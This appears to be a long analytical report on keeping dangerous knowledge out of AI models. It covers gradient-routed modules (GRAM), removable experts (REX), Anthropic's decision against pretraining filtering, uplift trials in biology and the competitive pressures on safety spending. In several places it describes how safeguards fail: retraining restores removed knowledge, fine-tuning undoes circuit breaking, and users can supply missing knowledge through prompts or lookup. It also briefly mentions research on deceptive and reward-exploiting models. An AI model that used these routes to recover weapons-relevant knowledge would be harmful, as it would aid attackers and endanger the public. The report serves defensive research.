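The set-aside neurons probably take up much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology because a passage changes a neuron's outgoing weights only to the extent that the neuron responds to it. The same mechanism probably makes damage from unlearning spread. Training on labelled virology has already made the set-aside neurons respond to the subject, so when the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, they respond again and their weights take a large share of the change. They also help predict the text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

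Shilov and colleagues found partial support for this when they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Spanish text changed the set-aside weights much more than English text did, even with all the masking switched off. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so the size of the changes alone can't explain why so little Spanish remained in those weights. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters too.

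The practical effect was large. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is easy to isolate, though, because it shares few words with English. Virology shares most of its vocabulary with immunology, so its leakage could be much higher.

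### GRAM: a module for each subject

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, at the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds a small group of extra neurons, a module, to every layer for each dual-use subject. With four subjects, the neurons in a layer produce

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + m₃ × module₃(h) + m₄ × module₄(h)

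where h is the layer's input, the core is the ordinary set of neurons, and each m is a switch set to 0 or 1. Four switches allow 2⁴ = 16 configurations of the same model.

When a training batch contains virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every such batch, while the core learns from only some and stays frozen for the rest. When a batch contains ordinary text, the core learns as usual. The researchers sometimes switch on a random module for these batches too, so that the core works well with or without one.

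Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights simply as frozen on dual-use text. In practice, Roland and colleagues froze them for about 70% of such batches in their first experiment and half in their second, because freezing them every time removes more of the dual-use knowledge but makes the model worse at everything else. On a compute ratio where 1 matches a model trained normally on everything, freezing them every time in the first experiment's setting gave 0.90 on general text and 0.69 on the removed subjects. Never freezing them gave 0.97 and 0.89.

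### The three experiments

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 26 million parameters on 2 million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. For comparison, the researchers also trained five models on filtered data. One saw none of the four topics, and the others each saw a different one of the four. They also tested MaxEnt, the unlearning method that makes a model uncertain about the forget set. The table gives compute ratios, and its last column shows how far the removed topics came back after retraining on 128 passages from each.

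| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performed about as well as filtering on every measure, with differences within the margin of error. MaxEnt removed less at first, and retraining restored nearly all of what it had removed. In one prompt, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

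The removed topics still had a ratio of 0.77, close to the 0.78 of the filtered models, which had never seen those topics. Both ratios are this high because a story about aliens consists mostly of ordinary language, which the models learn from the other 44 topics.

In the second experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed close to filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. Virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98 with its module on. The researchers then retrained the models on 512 passages from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while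 MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

They also switched on all four modules at once, which had never happened in training, and the model did as well on virology as it had with only the virology module on. This matters for the claim of 16 configurations because some users might need several modules at once. A hospital, for example, might need both virology and cybersecurity.

A model could lose ability in neighbouring subjects such as immunology, where Shilov and colleagues found a heavy tax, with little change in its score on general text.

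In a variant of this experiment, the researchers hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters. Filtering then left a ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, while GRAM left 0.60, though GRAM's general performance was slightly worse (0.96 against 0.99 for filtering). This is probably GRAM's best result, since no developer has perfect labels. However, the researchers hid labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and a module trained on typical documents might not absorb those as well. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as a question for future work.

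The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind a model trained on everything, and retraining restored less. The second trend is partly due to the test, because the retraining set stayed at about half a million tokens while the pretraining data grew a hundredfold. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

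Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, such as virology. The widening gap is between each model and an unrestricted model of the same size. A developer worried about weapons would care more about a model's absolute ability than about this gap.

### Where the saving comes from

GRAM needs about a fifth of filtering's training compute because the comparison assumes five versions of the model. Filtering requires a full training run for each version, while GRAM requires one run in total. The saving would be larger with 16 versions. A developer that wants only one restricted model for the public would save no compute by using GRAM, and filtering would be simpler.

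A simpler alternative to GRAM is to pretrain one model on filtered text and then train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, on each dangerous subject. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this took as much compute as GRAM and worked about as well. But the adapters interfered with one another when the researchers switched on all four, and they did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues also suspect that adapters would struggle with larger amounts of specialist text. Still, a company that already filters its data and has good labels could probably serve vetted users this way without changing how it pretrains.

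### Removable experts in a finished model

All these methods require the developer to plan ahead, before pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move dangerous knowledge into removable parts of models that already existed. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has these steps:

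1. Find the experts that the router uses more for dangerous text than for general text. Copy eight of them in each layer to create removable experts, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Dangerous text changes only the removable experts, and general text changes only the original ones. The router also learns to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. Delete the removable experts, then use RMU to clean up the dangerous knowledge that remains.
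4. Put the removable experts back for any further training, and delete them again before release.

The table shows accuracy at various stages for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Removable experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| RMU alone, no removable experts | 41.6 | 81.8 |
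| Deleted and cleaned up (public version) | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Removable experts put back (full version) | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| Public version fine-tuned directly | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 82.0 |

Jin and colleagues report that the deletion changes MMLU by less than 3 points, comparing the public version with the full version. But the full version had already lost 2.3 points compared with the original model, and the public version lost 5.2.

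Most of the loss was in neighbouring subjects. Across the three models they tested, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline in MMLU scores after biology removal, though they make up only 15% of the questions. The effect was clearest in Intern-S2, which scored 68.2% on those subjects after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, while the difference on all other subjects was only one point. Jin and colleagues argue that RMU suppresses answers to the dangerous questions, whereas REX also removes the surrounding knowledge. If so, thoroughly removing weapons-related biology also removes a good deal of ordinary biology. A narrower collection of dangerous papers might reduce that loss, but they didn't test one.

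Deleting the experts lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score by about 20 points, and the clean-up lowered it by another 30. The separation helped the removal withstand fine-tuning. After training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science material taken out, the score was back up to 78.8% with RMU alone, compared with 42.8% with REX.

That last figure applies only to a developer that still has the removable experts and can put them back during fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the public version can't do this, and fine-tuning that version directly raised its score to 63.0%. This undid about 60% of the removal, even though the fine-tuning wasn't meant to restore dangerous knowledge. For open-weight models, 63.0% is the more relevant number, and it is still better than RMU's 78.8%.

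The same laboratory has since used REX in its own model. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a report from the Safin team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a 35-billion-parameter model with a full version for authorised users and a public version without the removable experts. Moving the knowledge into these experts took about 67 million tokens of extra training, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. The team put biology and cybersecurity into a single set of experts, which is simpler but means a vetted virologist would also receive the hacking knowledge.

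### Obstacles to commercial use

Nobody has tried GRAM on a frontier-size model, and the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, not whether the models could help a scientist with an experiment or a programmer with a bug.

They also don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation. Jin and colleagues' results with a related method offer a mixed first hint. Even with the removable experts in place during fine-tuning, the public version of Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 55.0% on WMDP biology, but only from 26.3% to 29.8% on cybersecurity.

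GRAM also makes training harder to engineer. Developers usually split a large training batch into pieces and add up the gradients before changing the weights. In GRAM, the pieces may be meant for different modules, and simple addition mixes their gradients. At 200 million parameters, this mistake lowered the compute ratio on kept subjects from 1.11 to 0.75. Roland and colleagues had trained most of their smaller models that way and compensated by training them on more dual-use text. They fixed the problem for the 5-billion-parameter model but kept the extra text, which is why its virology score was unexpectedly high. They concede that frontier developers may prefer to avoid this complexity.

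The method's promoters are more confident about open-weight models. According to AE Studio's newsletter, Judd Rosenblatt, a GRAM co-author, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that America should build the most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous abilities before releasing it. The newsletter adds that the knowledge stayed removed even when attackers tried to train it back in. But the attack in the paper used only 512 passages per subject, and according to the paper, anyone with much more text or computing power would probably recover some of the knowledge.

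A user could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, or a very capable model could work it out. A reader raised this on LessWrong under a summary by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues. One reply was that the developer of a closed model could notice someone pasting in large amounts of virology, and that the user would at least need the computing power to process millions of tokens. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor prompts this way.

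Anthropic calls entanglement a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM, since some dangerous abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be".

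## Why Anthropic decided against relying on filtering

Anthropic's researchers have published work on both filtering and removable modules, but the company relies mainly on classifiers to keep its models from helping with weapons. The fullest public explanation by a developer's employee for not relying on filtering is an early 2026 post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic. Wei wrote that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit.

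### Wei's argument

Wei first explained that filtering is attractive because an attacker gains little by jailbreaking a model, or stealing its weights, if the model knows little about a dangerous subject. Few other safety measures offer this protection.

However, Anthropic found that removing only the text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had "relatively small effects" on what its models could do in those fields. Wei doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that many steps towards a weapon are ordinary laboratory science, which a narrow filter leaves in the training data.

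Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei conceded that more research might have improved them, but expected this would also have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would have made the models much less useful to scientists, and Wei wasn't convinced that the lower risk from weapons would make up for it.

Wei also expected filtering to work less well over time, because models increasingly look things up instead of relying on what they learned in training. Wei wrote that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" too, but that the filtering didn't give enough assurance against misuse. "This kind of data" could mean training examples in which a model does research, or the pages that a model retrieves.

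Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, screening models that Anthropic trains from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. Wei said they protect well, extend to new kinds of threat and are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. The best filter in Chen and colleagues' 2025 report was a small classifier of this type, applied to training documents instead of conversations. The argument about adaptability therefore depends largely on when the classifier is used. Anthropic can retrain and replace a classifier that screens conversations while the main model stays in service, but if the same classifier filters training data, its mistakes affect the model until the next pretraining run.

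Wei limited the conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. The balance could differ for other threats. Wei didn't rule out filtering subjects with little or no legitimate use, or papers on AI control, which studies how to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing harm. Chen and colleagues had similarly suggested removing AI research that describes how a model could deceive people or exploit flaws in its rewards. Few customers would miss such papers, although safety researchers who use the model for work might.

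Only part of Wei's argument comes from experiments. Anthropic tried narrow and broad filters and found the results unsatisfactory. But Wei was estimating when he said a better filter would have required heavy losses in science, and forecasting when he said lookup would become more important.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that anecdotes from inside a frontier company are useful but that people needed more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. Wei had given no effect sizes. O'Brien asked how far dangerous abilities had fallen compared with neighbouring ones, and whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a filter with several stages. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or expert-designed tasks for AI agents, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from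 simpler ones.

O'Brien's most specific question was what had replaced the removed text. In his own project, he said, replacing the flagged documents with extra copies of general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. This technique, called upsampling, could let developers filter broadly while losing much less harmless knowledge than Wei feared.

The published results fit that claim but don't isolate the effect. The MMLU loss shrank from 1.7 points to 0.1 when O'Brien's team added the classifier in the final stage of training and replaced the removed text with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that the classifier nearly halved the share of final-stage documents removed, to 4.96%, so the better score could come from the replacement text, from removing fewer documents, or from both.

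O'Brien concluded that a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous abilities. He based this on multiple-choice tests of models with 7 billion parameters, and he acknowledged the limits of such tests. A working virologist also needs far more than college biology, and Wei expected filtering to weaken models at that more advanced level.

O'Brien proposed a second model for those users. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might be useful for work up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the other version further on the text the filter removed, and offer it only to people who register in advance, such as biologists.

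Anthropic considers training two separate frontier models prohibitively expensive, but in O'Brien's plan the two versions share the expensive pretraining. The developer would pay for some extra training, a second round of fine-tuning and a second set of tests. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models relearned medical text very quickly, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would be an advantage in this plan. Roland and colleagues' low-rank adapters were a small-scale version of the same idea.

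Anthropic already divides its users similarly. According to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity are advanced enough to be misused, so the company limits Mythos to vetted users and offers everyone else Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so Fable's weights still contain the dangerous knowledge. Under O'Brien's plan they wouldn't, and Anthropic already has a process for vetting the users who would need the version that does.

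### Two accounts from one company

Wei's post and Chen and colleagues' August 2025 report may describe results of similar size, even though the post reads like a reversal of the report. The report concluded that filtering could make models safer without compromising their usefulness, and O'Brien had welcomed it as support for his own results. Its 33% reduction was a fall of only 2.9 points in accuracy. A researcher who wants to know whether filtering works at all could fairly call that a success, while someone deciding whether a model is safe to release could fairly call it a small effect.

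Chen and colleagues also left open how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or by putting information in the prompt, as lookup does. Anthropic may have learned more since then. It had reportedly filtered some weapons-related text for Claude Opus 4 without bringing the model clearly below its risk threshold, which would explain a more pessimistic view of filtering. It may also have found classifiers easier to improve. Wei's post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

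### The open-book experiment

*Deep Ignorance* tested the lookup argument directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. An expert was supposed to know the answer without help, while a non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, without the relevant passage in the prompt ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

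The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could read the facts they had never learned. The team then added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on the chosen subject. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when they were given the answer.

That combination would suit a company that keeps its weights private. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, since ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally undo circuit breaking. When the team fine-tuned the models on dangerous papers and also supplied the passage, all of the defences failed.

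The open-book test was easy in one important way, because the team chose the right passage and handed it over. A person or an AI agent working on a real project has to realise what is missing, find it, judge whether the source is reliable and combine it with other material. Each of these steps can fail, and the failures add up. As a rough illustration, suppose a task depends on ten facts, and the model needs all of them. Its chance of having any one fact is

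k + (1 − k) × s

where k is the chance that it learned the fact in training and s is the chance that it can find and correctly use a fact it didn't learn. The table assumes that k is 90% for an unfiltered model and 20% for a filtered one, and that the ten facts are independent of one another.

| Chance of finding and using a missing fact (s) | Unfiltered model completes the task | Filtered model completes the task |
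|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | almost never |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why both sides have a point. A filter can be a serious obstacle while lookup is unreliable but close to useless once lookup is nearly perfect. Wei was betting that models are moving down the table, which seems right for agents in general. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own, whereas GPT-4 could only explain the steps. It is harder to say how far models have moved on dangerous subjects, because some of the necessary material may be unpublished or scattered across sources.

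### What lookup leaves of filtering's value

One response to O'Brien was that filtering is redundant for a closed model. If the developer can stop the model from looking up and using dangerous material, for instance with a classifier, the same safeguard could also stop a model that already has the knowledge. But classifiers miss some cases, and filtering can still help with those. Filtering also means that the dangerous material has to enter the conversation as text, where a classifier is more likely to catch it than if the model answered from memory in its own words.

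Nobody screens conversations with open-weight models, and EleutherAI pointed out when it announced *Deep Ignorance* that users can trivially remove safeguards added after training. If the training data was filtered, an attacker still has to collect the missing documents. But they can also connect the model to a search engine, with no developer watching what it retrieves.

In 2025, O'Brien and his co-authors argued in a footnote that a model's ability to look up dangerous information was a limited worry, because anyone with a search tool could find the information without the model. O'Brien (2026) calls this a mistake that came from thinking about chatbots. He says he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a person who could find the dangerous papers alone might still get much further with an agent that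 reads and applies them.

O'Brien now thinks his paper painted "a too rosy picture" and should have stressed that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models. He wants methods that prevent a model from learning the target knowledge later or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt, and he thinks these need new science more than money. He also worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. His example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Its Chinese developer had reduced its hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). O'Brien considers the results on the developer's own benchmarks fairly weak.

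The best-known reply to Wei came from someone who has since moved towards Wei's view of lookup. He hasn't withdrawn his complaint that Wei gave too little evidence about the downsides of filtering, and he still considers filtering a useful first step.

### Whether a model could work the knowledge out

A capable model might be able to work out the missing information, as humans once did, without looking it up. A commenter on O'Brien's 2025 announcement argued that enough training in physics and chemistry could make this possible, especially if the user describes the desired effect without naming the weapon. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove general science from the training data or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model far less useful.

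In 2025 the commenter conceded that models were bad at this kind of invention, but that is less reassuring now. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked what to do next. The proposed experiments largely matched a study that scientists had carried out but not published. This shows that models can plan research whose results they can't have memorised, though it doesn't test whether a model can re-derive knowledge that was filtered out, since GPT-5.5 may have read a great deal about the subject.

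The filtering experiments give mixed evidence. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew, the opposite of what the re-derivation argument implies. But their models were small and probably couldn't have reconstructed much. Marosi and Antal's chess models did learn most of a withheld skill from the rest of their training.

A filter will probably protect specific measurements for longer than general methods, because measurements are harder to re-derive by reasoning. A model that reasons well may be able to work out why a procedure needs a certain step. But it can't deduce a number that somebody found by trial and error, such as the temperature at which a particular culture grows best, unless its training data includes related measurements. It would have to look the number up or have someone run the experiment.

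### What the forgone protection is worth

Wei weighed the reduced risk from weapons against the benefits to science, so the size of that risk matters as much as the size of the tax. If AI models hardly help a would-be attacker, Anthropic gave up little safety by not filtering.

The largest public laboratory trial suggests that AI models gave novices modest help in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in laboratory work. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,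 with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI models (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4 | 18.8 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| Actual result | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Only four people with AI models and five without them finished, so the trial provides little evidence about large effects either way. The success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

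Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. The difference was larger, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

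These figures compare using a model with using none. A filtered model would still have explained how to grow cells and use the equipment, so in this setting filtering could have prevented only part of an already modest effect. Cell culture, where the models seemed to help most, is a basic skill in thousands of harmless laboratories. No narrow filter would remove it, which supports Wei's claim that an effective filter would have to be very broad. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, which makes this limitation more worrying.

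The help is probably greater now. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the trial's transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the original 56. Some of the apparent lack of manual skill was therefore bad advice from the models, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

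The effect was already large on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better working alone. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's test of practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken it.

Anthropic's own assessments have also become more serious. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It said the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic expressed some uncertainty about this judgement, and MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, called for new third-party tests and larger trials with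 human participants.

Putting a value on the risk involves even more guesswork. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If they are right, a filter that prevented a quarter of that extra risk would be worth a great deal, because outbreaks can kill millions of people. But forecasters also expected AI models to more than double the success rate in the original trial, and the models did not do so.

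Anthropic probably gave up little protection by not relying on filtering in mid-2025, when its models were less capable. It is likely giving up more now, because its models know more and make fewer mistakes. But the same progress has made filtering less effective, because the models are also better at looking up information that a filter would remove.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

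Wei and O'Brien disagree mostly about quantities that someone could measure:

- How filtering scales. A developer could train pairs of models with and without a filter, at several sizes approaching the frontier and on equal amounts of text. It would need to report dangerous and ordinary biology in the same units.
- How broad the filter has to be. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts, which experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. SecureBio designed it partly to guide decisions about what to exclude from pretraining. Testing what filters of different breadth do to each set would show how much ordinary biology a developer has to sacrifice.
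- How much replacement text helps. This requires two models with exactly the same documents removed, only one of which gets extra harmless biology in their place.
- What scientists lose. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data, which is closer to real work than MMLU.
- How much protection survives lookup. Researchers could give filtered and unfiltered models the same long tasks, with and without a live search tool, and calculate

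share of protection left = (unfiltered score − filtered score, with search) ÷ (unfiltered score − filtered score, without search)

A result near 0 would vindicate Wei on lookup, and a result near 1 would mean that it hardly matters.

A laboratory trial with three groups (internet only, a filtered model and an unfiltered model) would give the most direct answer, but it would have to be large. If 5% of one group and 10% of another completed the work, then by the standard formula each group would need about 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need nearly 1,300 people in total, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had. It would need fewer if it counted the steps each person completed.

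Most of the other measurements require expensive pretraining. O'Brien said in his reply to Wei that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources but avoid revealing details of their pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

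## The argument that competition deters developers from paying

Wei's reasons for not relying on filtering were technical, and a better filter might resolve them. The economic explanation for developers' hesitation would apply even to a filter that worked well. A developer that removes dangerous knowledge bears the whole safety tax, while most of the benefit goes to people who may never be its customers, such as those an attack would have harmed. A rival that skips the measure can sell a slightly better or cheaper model and win customers from the careful developer.

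Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies in most industries make their products safe because customers pay more for safe products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm from an unsafe model also falls on people other than the customer, just as a car with faulty brakes can hit a pedestrian.

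A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million, or one-twentieth of the harm, even if a court would take everything it has. A developer that cared only about profit would spend no more than that on prevention. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to study a bad case, but they don't believe this is true, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

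### Two developers and one safety measure

Competition adds to the problem. In an invented example, two developers each earn 100. A safety measure costs 3 to adopt and saves the adopter 5 in legal claims and damage to its reputation. If only one adopts the measure, that developer loses 12 in sales to the other.

| | Rival adopts | Rival doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer adopts** | 102 each | Developer 90, rival 112 |
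| **Developer doesn't adopt** | Developer 112, rival 90 | 100 each |

If the rival doesn't adopt, the developer earns 100 by not adopting and 90 by adopting. If the rival adopts, the developer earns 112 by not adopting and 102 by adopting. The developer earns 10 more by not adopting in either case, so neither developer adopts and each earns 100, although each would earn 102 if both adopted.

The decision follows a simple rule:

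adopt if private benefit > direct cost + lost sales

Here the private benefit is 5, and the direct cost and lost sales total 15. Adopting would pay off if lost sales fell far enough or the private benefit rose above 15. If lost sales fell to 1, a lone adopter would earn 101, more than the 100 each developer earns when neither adopts, and adopting would also be the better response to a rival that adopts. If the private benefit rose to 16 instead, a lone adopter would again earn 101, and two adopters would earn 113 each.

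The rule does not include the benefit to the public. The developers gain from adopting together only because their private benefit of 5 exceeds the direct cost of 3. If the private benefit were 2, each would earn 99 when both adopted, and neither would want an agreement, no matter how many lives the measure saved.

Askell and colleagues analyse such choices with a probability p that the other company will cooperate. In this example, adopting is worth p × 102 + (1 − p) × 90, and holding out is worth p × 112 + (1 − p) × 100. Holding out earns 10 more for every value of p, so trust alone gives a company no financial reason to adopt. Trust starts to matter if holding out alone becomes less profitable. For example, if customers and journalists blame a lone holdout, so that it earns 101 instead of 112, adopting is more profitable when p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

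An agreement is also easier to sustain if the developers face the original choice every year. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 10 in the first year. Once the other retaliates by dropping the measure, both earn 100 instead of 102, so the developer that cheated loses 2 in every later year. After five such years, these losses cancel its gain. A patient company might therefore keep the agreement, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

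### Races to be first

Developers may also compete to reach a powerful AI system first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race with a single winner. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score wins:

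score = c − s

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

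s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, every team chooses full safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts its precautions whenever its rival is close behind.

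How well this applies to removing knowledge depends on the size of the safety tax. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so when μ is 1, full safety lowers the score by the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. With five teams and an enmity of 1, every team chooses full safety once μ reaches 5, when full safety lowers the score by a fifth of that gap. The race model therefore applies better to precautions that greatly reduce performance than to a filter that lowers an MMLU score by a point. But it is too optimistic in assuming that no outcome is worse for a team than causing a disaster, because when an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the developer.

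The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants to a market often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they describe their analysis as one of pessimistic scenarios. So far no AI developer has won outright. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The most-used model typically kept first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025.

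### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The clearest public example of competition shaping a safety policy is Anthropic's 24 February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that promise and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

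Anthropic's stated reason was a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted.

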